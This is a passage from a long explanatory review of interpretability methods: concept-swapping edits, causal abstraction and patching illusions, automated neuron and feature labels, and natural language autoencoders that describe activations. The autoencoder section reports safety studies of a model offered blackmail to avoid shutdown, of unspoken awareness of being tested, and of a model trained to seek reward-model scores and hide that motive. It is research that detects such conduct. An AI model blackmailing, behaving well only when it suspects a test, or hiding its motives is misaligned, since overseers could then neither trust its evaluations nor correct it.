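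They also found a direction for each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, then split each direction into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the amounts of the relevant J-lens directions fixed. So most of what a probe detects about a concept may have little to do with how the model uses it.

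Which information the model uses also depends on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 has "Spanish" active in the lens whether it is naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it or simply continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the reported language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. By Harding's test, the model would count as using the information in this state for the first two tasks but not the third.

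The lens is less useful for explaining BERT's mistake. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with an adjective when it had to, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. It appeared only when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. A model can evidently use parts of speech without the directions it uses to talk about them, and BERT may well handle grammar the same way.

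The J-lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. When they swapped such concepts (countries, months, animals and numbers) for others of the same kind across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the intervention. Swaps between numbers did particularly badly. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its working representation of them does not line up with the directions for number words.

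Anthropic reports that blocking many of these directions at once leaves Claude able to speak fluently and recall simple facts, but removes what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Content attributions often come together as a small algorithm, such as "find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital". Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network implements such an algorithm. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts developed it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). In the Dallas case, the test would go like this:

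1. Match the algorithm's variable, "which state", to some internal state of the network.
2. Run both the algorithm and the network on the Dallas prompt and on the Oakland prompt.
3. In the algorithm's Dallas run, set the variable to its value from the Oakland run, "California". The algorithm now returns "Sacramento".
4. In the network's Dallas run, replace the matched state with the one from the Oakland run. This is called an interchange intervention.
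5. Check whether the network also returns "Sacramento", and repeat with many other pairs of prompts.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree. It is more informative if the prompts also contain different questions. Suppose the Dallas prompt is about the state's largest city, while the Oakland prompt is still about the state's capital. If the copied internal state represents California, the network should output "Los Angeles". If the copied internal state already contains the answer to the Oakland prompt, the network will probably output "Sacramento".

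Harding sees her interventions as a low-effort way to help find such matches, but she doubts that copying states can deal with misrepresentation. To correct BERT's representation of "waltzes", a researcher might copy the activation at "minuets" from "John danced minuets across the room". The researcher would have to assume that BERT represents "minuets" correctly and that the two activations don't differ in any other way that matters. Even then, the researcher would learn only what BERT does with a state taken from another sentence, which is not always what it would have done if it had represented the original sentence correctly.

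### The patching illusion

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to match to a variable, so they often search for one that makes the interventions succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a search can find a direction the network does not normally use.

In a simple example, a network receives a number x, and its three neurons take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also carries x but has no effect on the output. The second would have a strong effect if it changed, but it is always 0.

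Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The activation is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. The average of the first two neurons is 0.5 for x = 1 and 2.5 for x = 5, so to make the first average match the second, the patch adds 2 to both neurons. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be if the direction carried x to the output. But the size of the patch came from the first neuron, which the output does not read, and the patch changed the output through the second neuron, which was dormant and had nothing to do with x.

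Makelov, Lange and Nanda report finding such directions in GPT-2 models too. One can test for them by removing the part of the direction that the later layers ignore. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 for every input, so patching it changes nothing.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s 'Interpretability Illusion' Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and his colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection about breadth has some merit, because a network may spread a variable over several neurons, including some that later layers ignore, and a direction that includes the ignored neurons can still reasonably describe where the variable is. But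 the example still shows that a network can respond to an edit through a route that played no part in its original answer. If such an edit made BERT accept the "waltzes" sentence, the edit would not explain why BERT had rejected the sentence.

How researchers found their direction therefore matters. If they had averaged the activations for each value of x and taken the difference, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions, the direction could not have included the second neuron, because that neuron never varied. The emotion vectors came from stories, and the J-lens directions came from ordinary prompts. Neither team chose its directions for producing blackmail or the number of legs on an ant, so a search for successful edits cannot explain their results.

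### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows, in principle, an arbitrarily complicated mapping between algorithm and network, so a variable need not correspond to a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such mappings can match any network to any algorithm. They also fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights, using a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The mappings reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, although the models could not do the task.

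This is possible because, as long as each input produces a different activation, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable itself. When an intervention changes that value, the mapping can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The same problem arises with probes powerful enough to learn the linguistic task themselves, although the mapping writes to the network as well as reading from it.

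Allowing only linear mappings blocks the trick, but then the conclusion depends on the network representing the variable linearly, which it might not. Harding's requirement that a probe be a plausible stand-in for the later layers suggests a better standard, though she regards which probes meet it as an open problem. Testing on new material also helps, because a mapping that merely fits its examples has no particular reason to work on others. For example, a researcher could fit a mapping on questions about capitals and check whether it works, unchanged, on questions about largest cities.

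### One successful edit, several contents

Even when an edit changes the output through a mechanism the network uses, it may not show what the edited internal state represents. When an edit makes Haiku say "Sacramento", the edited state might represent California, the US state that contains Oakland, or the place whose capital comes next. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that a belief, a representation of the instructions and a disposition towards one output could all respond in the same way to the same edit of a written description of activations.

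Researchers can separate these candidates by making the same edit in cases where the candidates predict different outputs, but not by running more interventions of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped "France" for "China" and asked for the capital, the language and the continent. The model gave China's answer each time. A state that meant only "the answer is Beijing" could not have produced the other two answers, although the state might still mean something like "the country we are discussing, whichever it is".

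Suppose the researcher finds an edit at "waltzes" that meets Harding's conditions and changes BERT's answer to "grammatical". The edit may have made the later layers treat the word as a noun, or it may have made them more likely to accept any sentence. She can find out which by making the same edit in "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the edit makes BERT treat the word as a noun, BERT should now reject this sentence because it no longer has a verb. If the edit only favours acceptance, BERT will still accept it.

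## Testing written labels for neurons and features

A researcher who suspects that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb already knows which property to look for, but a researcher with a sparse autoencoder has unlabeled features and must find out what each one represents. The largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, too many to label by hand, so researchers now mostly use language models to write the labels and to grade them. A label such as "verbs" is a claim about what a feature represents, and the usual way to test it is to predict from the label which inputs will activate the feature.

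### Overlap with regions of images

Researchers automated labelling for image classifiers well before language models could help. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images covering about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the images are annotated pixel by pixel, and one pixel can count as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

A neuron in such a classifier produces a coarse map of where in the image it is active. Bau and colleagues enlarged each map to the size of the image and kept only the strongest 0.5% of the neuron's responses across the whole collection. They then compared these regions with the regions for each concept:

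overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

The neuron received the label with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their pixels.

To check the labels, raters looked at the 15 image patches that activated a neuron most and decided whether the label described most of them. For neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse partly because the method could only choose from its list. For example, it labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

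Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer into random new directions. This lost no information, but the new directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. In that network, at least, single neurons are much better candidates for labels than random directions.

### Predicting activations from a label

In 2023, a team at OpenAI replaced the fixed list of concepts with labels in ordinary English. The method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, has three steps:

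1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 gets only the label and a set of texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, though its scores improved when it had to generate counterexamples and revise its labels.

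### False positives and false negatives

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and treated each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and on nothing else. The label "days of the week" produced a false positive when its neuron was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence, and a false negative when the neuron was active on part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

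To find false positives, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. They then calculated:

precision = cases that fit the label and activate the neuron / cases that fit the label

recall = cases that fit the label and activate the neuron / cases that activate the neuron

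Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. So the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the examples that fit their labels, and half of the passages that activated them did not fit. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the labels did carry some information about their own neurons. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but within that range the higher scores did not indicate more accurate labels.

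The original test missed these errors because it used ten texts for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

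Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to check whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. For example, if the neurons that represent the year in "The year after 2023 is" get their values from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer "2001". For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they swapped the values of the neurons whose labels for that concept had scored highest. On most tasks, this was about as effective as swapping the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

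Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept in the test sentences worked far better than choosing them by label, so the poor results were at least partly due to the labels. Single neurons may also be too small a unit, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing just one had the expected effect.

Some labels are too vague to test well. More than 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL data contain the phrase "related to". One label is "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this predicts activity on "mozzarella", so the label's precision depends on what the tester decides.

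### Why a poor label can look right

Suppose that a neuron is active on 1% of texts. Its label fits 60% of those, including all the strongest examples, and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 texts, that gives:

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 600 | 990 | 1,590 |
| Label does not fit | 400 | 98,010 | 98,410 |

Only 600 of the 1,590 texts that fit the label activate the neuron, so the label's precision is about 38%. Someone who read the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly would find that the label fit every one.

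Many researchers test labels on equal numbers of active and silent texts. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses 50 of each. In such a test, the invented label would fit 30 of the active texts and, on average, half a text among the silent ones. Its precision would appear to be 98%, and its F1 would be 0.75 instead of 0.46. The balanced test understates false positives because silent texts normally outnumber active ones by 99 to 1. Accuracy is also misleading, since the label is right for 98.6% of all texts, while the label "this neuron is never active" would be right for 99%.

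The 38% matters most for explaining outputs, because someone who infers that the neuron was active just from a text fitting the label will usually be wrong.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures by spoiling correct labels. They made some labels too narrow by removing half of the inputs they covered, and others too broad by adding random inputs until they covered twice as many. A useful measure should score the spoiled labels lower. Only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity (a close relative of correlation), F1, the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall.

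Recall does not penalise labels for being too broad. If a neuron responds only to cats and dogs, "animal" fits its strongest examples as well as "pet" does. Researchers effectively measure recall when they show people only those examples, as Bau and colleagues did.

Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it across all inputs, but failed when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most, as in the OpenAI method. They also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 across all inputs and 0.66 when half of them were the most activating ones.

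### Recent results for language models

EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. Scoring has also become simpler, because the model that tests a label no longer has to predict a number for every token. In detection, it predicts whether a text should activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fuzzing, in which the model is given a text with some words marked and predicts whether those words fit the label.

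Some of these tests can be passed without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels. The site cuts each positive example to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation usually in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, while the language models that read the labels managed 83.8%. (The site does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. A rule that only counts the marks, and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%.)

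Chen found no sign that the language models had followed the middle-token cue, though only 16 examples per model could have shown it. But the 83.8% is weak evidence for the labels, because ignoring them can give a higher figure. The OpenAI data have a similar flaw, because the strongest examples come first in each file. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five texts and none in the others gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

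For a fairer test, Chen cut passages at random positions and also tested each feature with another feature's label. Over 49 features, a commercial prediction model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the labels contain information about when features are active, although 0.331 is far below a perfect correlation of 1.

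Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*) repeatedly scored features of two language models while varying the texts, the model that wrote the labels and the wording. In the smaller model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in correlation scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores hardly changed, but on most measures the ten best features in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Someone who picks a feature to explain an output because its label scored well may therefore have picked one that scored well by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall, although it also varied a lot with the choice of texts.

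Labels that are too broad are less likely to pass some of the latest tests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write labels and test each other's. The negative examples include texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. A label like "year 2000 and 2001" should fail on these texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes labels from examples at every level of activation and has a model predict the level for other documents. A label that describes only the strongest examples should do badly.

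### Recent results for image models

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge labels for neurons in image models against each neuron's activity on all kinds of images, not only the ones that activated it most. Having raters check one label against every image in the set would have cost about $600. The researchers instead sampled mostly the images that would most affect the correlation between the raters' judgments and the neuron's activity, then corrected for the uneven sampling. This cut the cost to $0.72 per label.

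Oikarinen and colleagues compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with captions, came second with 0.16. Two newer methods that use large language models averaged 0.12. The researchers suggest that these two methods produce labels that are too specific because they focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, whereas Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations.

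A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activity. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which makes all of these figures too low. But the figures may also be low because short labels are a poor match for neurons that respond to several things. Linear Explanations can also produce labels like "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In an automated test on one classifier, a version of the method scored 0.18 when it was limited to one concept and 0.29 when it used about four. The longer labels are more accurate, but they make it harder to say what a neuron represents.

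More specific labels are not always better. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts a neuron's strongest images into groups, proposes concepts for each group and then checks them. It describes one neuron with cues such as "short dense coat", where earlier methods may give only "dog". The new label is an improvement if the neuron does not respond to dogs with long coats, but if it responds to them more weakly, the label omits part of what activates the neuron.

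In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to concepts that people had marked in images. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute to check whether the features responded when the matching attribute changed. This is a stronger test than comparing unrelated photographs, which differ in many ways at once. Autoencoders with very many features sometimes did worse on it than those with a moderate number.

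### Labels for what a feature does

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in either case.

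In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) labeled features by their effects on the model's output. Their first method multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into scores for the next token. The tokens with the highest results are the ones the feature promotes most directly. Their second method holds the feature at a high value while the model reads random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, another language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

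One of their features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words to do with war. A reader told only where the feature is active would not expect it to promote words about war, and one told only which words it promotes might look for it in texts about battles. Together, the two facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

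Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe a feature's effects. They produced three sets of texts by steering a model with the labelled feature and with each of two random features, then had a judge model pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2, a small Google model, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels based on texts that activate the feature, and 57% and 55% of the time with two kinds of label based on the feature's effects.

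The ranking was reversed when the test was how well labels predict activity. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, labels based on activating texts passed 86% of the time, and the other two kinds passed 71% and 74%. In this test, a model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that do not, and the label passes if the first five activate the neuron more on average. The test is lenient because one sentence that strongly activates the neuron can raise the average enough to pass. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

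Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the label based on effects was a more general version of the other. For another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the "war" feature, and for 13% they had no clear relation. So for about a third of these features, a label that passed the test of when the feature is active still left out much of what the feature does.

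Labels that describe a feature's effects can also help find the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features from Gemma 2 that were considered dead because no text in a large sample had activated them, and wrote prompts using the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Many of the residual stream features had therefore seemed dead only because the sample lacked text that activates them.

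These methods can describe only effects that show up as particular tokens, and the first works poorly in early layers, whose effects depend on how later layers use their output. In the grammaticality task, BERT has only two possible outputs, so such a label could at most describe a feature as favouring "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". That would be worth knowing, but the researcher still would not know whether the feature has anything to do with verbs.

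She would need a label for each side. Suppose a feature labeled "verbs" is active at "waltzes", and the label has high precision and recall on ordinary text. The feature could still have nothing to do with the error if later layers use it only to match verbs with their subjects. If suppressing it doesn't change BERT's answer on this sentence or others like it, she should look for another feature.

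## Testing written descriptions of whole activations

Hundreds of features can be active on a single token, so explaining an output from feature labels requires combining many of them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation in a few short pieces of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Chalnev independently developed a closely related one.

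An NLA's description applies to one activation, at one token of one text, so it needs a different kind of test from a label such as "verbs", which predicts which texts will activate a feature. Researchers give the description to a second model, have it rebuild the activation, and measure how close the result is to the original.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

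- The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a description. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and researchers insert the activation where the numbers for a word would normally go.
- The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation or the original text, and outputs its best guess at the activation. It has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

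Plain copies of the language model don't work, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. Researchers cut off texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. They then show Claude Opus 4.5 the text, but not the activation, and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

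Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation well, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. This objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

To keep descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty. Šekrst and Geld explain that it measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Harding's control condition does.

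The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to h̄)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the activations. If the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.75, 0.25) for the first and (0.25, 0.75) for the second, each squared error is 0.125, and the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. The FVE would be 0 if the reconstructor always output the average, and 1 if it recovered both activations exactly.

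The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What NLAs found in Claude

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to explain Claude's behaviour, they checked each case study by another method instead of relying on the FVE.

In one of them, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. To test whether the model had planned this rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation at the line break. This worked roughly half the time, and the most common endings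 were "mouse" and "house". Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus's rhyme, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5. For Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but in Opus the plan may lie partly in other layers or at other tokens.

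Adding a "mouse" direction might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicates that even numbers earn a reward, the user asks for an odd number, and Opus almost always gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The edit did not mention any particular number, but Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. However, Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

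The most practically useful case involved a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is good support for their explanation of where the behaviour came from, because those examples might easily not have existed. But it doesn't show that the states the NLA described made the model switch languages.

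NLAs also helped explain why Opus ignored a rigged calculator. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. A diagram of which features affected which others, like the one in the Dallas experiment, confirmed this. Features for "ends with 91" were active before the tool call, and they influenced the model's response more than the tool's result did.

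### Unspoken awareness of tests

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and it wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but one NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Of 50 coding sessions at Anthropic, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's own output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*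 (2026), gives a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from test awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The rate mostly moved as they expected. They warn that it is only a relative measure, so a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident.

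Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that anyone has shown it to be a belief. A state that represented artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would react to the same changes. This objection seems right about the comparisons and rewrites. One of the descriptions counted as aware was "consistent with swebench task format", and a model could represent that without suspecting that it was being tested. The objection is weaker against the steering, because the researchers derived their direction by comparing two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. Even so, the model could represent the idea of a test without believing that it was in one.

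Researchers can test descriptions against a known answer by training a model to have a particular motive. Anthropic used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models (the programs that grade answers in training), and to hide this motive. For example, it put chocolate into recipes. AI auditors with an NLA, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for those without an NLA. The descriptions evidently contained true information that the auditors could not easily find elsewhere, although the auditors still failed in most runs.

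### Perfect recovery from false descriptions

Suppose a language model has the activation (1, 0) after a text about cats and (0, 1) after a text about buses. An accurate verbalizer describes them as "a text about cats" and "a text about buses", and the reconstructor turns each description back into the right activation. Now swap the two descriptions and train the reconstructor on the swapped pairs:

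| What the text is about | Activation | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | "a text about buses" | (1, 0) |
| Buses | (0, 1) | "a text about cats" | (0, 1) |

Recovery is perfect, so the FVE is 1, but both descriptions are false. The original reconstructor would have exposed the swap, because it would have turned "a text about buses" into (0, 1), making each squared error 2 and the FVE 1 − 2/0.5 = −3. In an NLA, however, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions it is supposed to test.

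A real reconstructor has to handle activations it never saw in training, so it can't just memorise pairs. But it could learn a rule such as "exchange cats and buses". Such a blatant swap is unlikely, because the warm start gives the verbalizer sensible summaries to begin with and the penalty discourages it from changing how it writes. Both safeguards are separate from the reconstruction score, though, so a high FVE alone gives no reason to think the descriptions are true.

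### False words that help reconstruction

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found something close to the swap in small transformers trained on 120,000 stories. The stories all follow templates, so we know which facts the network has read by any point. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA described the activation as "a story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and added that she goes on to paint. This description scored 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

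Dingeto then changed one word at a time. Replacing the false words lowered the score by 0.10 ("market"), 0.11 ("mirror") and 0.14 ("paint"), while replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor relied far more on the false words than on the true one. "Paint" could not have been a misreading of the activation, because the story had not yet reached Mia's activity.

Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they appeared in all five runs with standard training. To show that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. In the affected places, 53% to 89% of claims mattered to the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the new one, while true claims kept their effect.

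Dingeto saw signs of the same thing in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Of the words its descriptions stated, 48% mattered to the score, but only 6% were true. Tests on NLAs for much larger models have found little sign of private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Dingeto reports a similar result for a public NLA for Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrases kept 89% of the score, while hiding the meaningful words left only 4%.

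These tests show that the reconstructor responds to meaning rather than peculiar wording, but they would not detect a consistent swap of meanings. A reconstructor that has learned to turn "a text about buses" into the activation for cats would probably do the same with "writing on the subject of buses" or a French translation. Only a reconstructor that learned English from another source would reveal the swap.

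### When the warm start is false

In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers warm-started one NLA on Claude's ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After the warm start, the first NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the second 0.33. By the end of reinforcement learning, the second had almost caught up, at 0.68 compared with 0.70. But when Claude checked the descriptions against the original texts, the second NLA's claims had an average accuracy score of 0.7%, compared with 7.6% for the first. The first had scored 21% before reinforcement learning, so its descriptions had become less accurate as reconstruction improved.

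This differs from the cat-and-bus swap in that even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The reconstruction may depend mostly on that word, since an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and little data, so we can't apply its accuracy figures to Claude.

Reinforcement learning did remove pure padding. When every warm-start summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor. A false claim can remain if it varies with the activation or accompanies something else that does.

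### The general theme and the specific claims

Most NLAs don't have deliberately false warm starts. Dingeto tested an ordinary one, the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. A claim counted as mattering if changing it lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only about 2% of the claims mattered. This is a lower bound, because the score is not very sensitive. In a related check, the score detected a topic that was definitely in the activation only 28% of the time. The descriptions as a whole still scored 0.84, so most of that score must have come from the general theme.

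Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar contrast by using the reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor selected an activation's own description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's own description as true, although it may have contained false claims, so the test was somewhat imprecise.

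Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the same pattern for Opus 4.6, with claims about a text's theme true more often than claims about names or quotations. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular source that the text did not mention. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to reliably test any single claim. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes. Reading this way works for "the user is Russian", but the explanation of BERT's error depends on the detail of whether the network took one word for a noun or a verb.

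### Better reconstruction without better explanations

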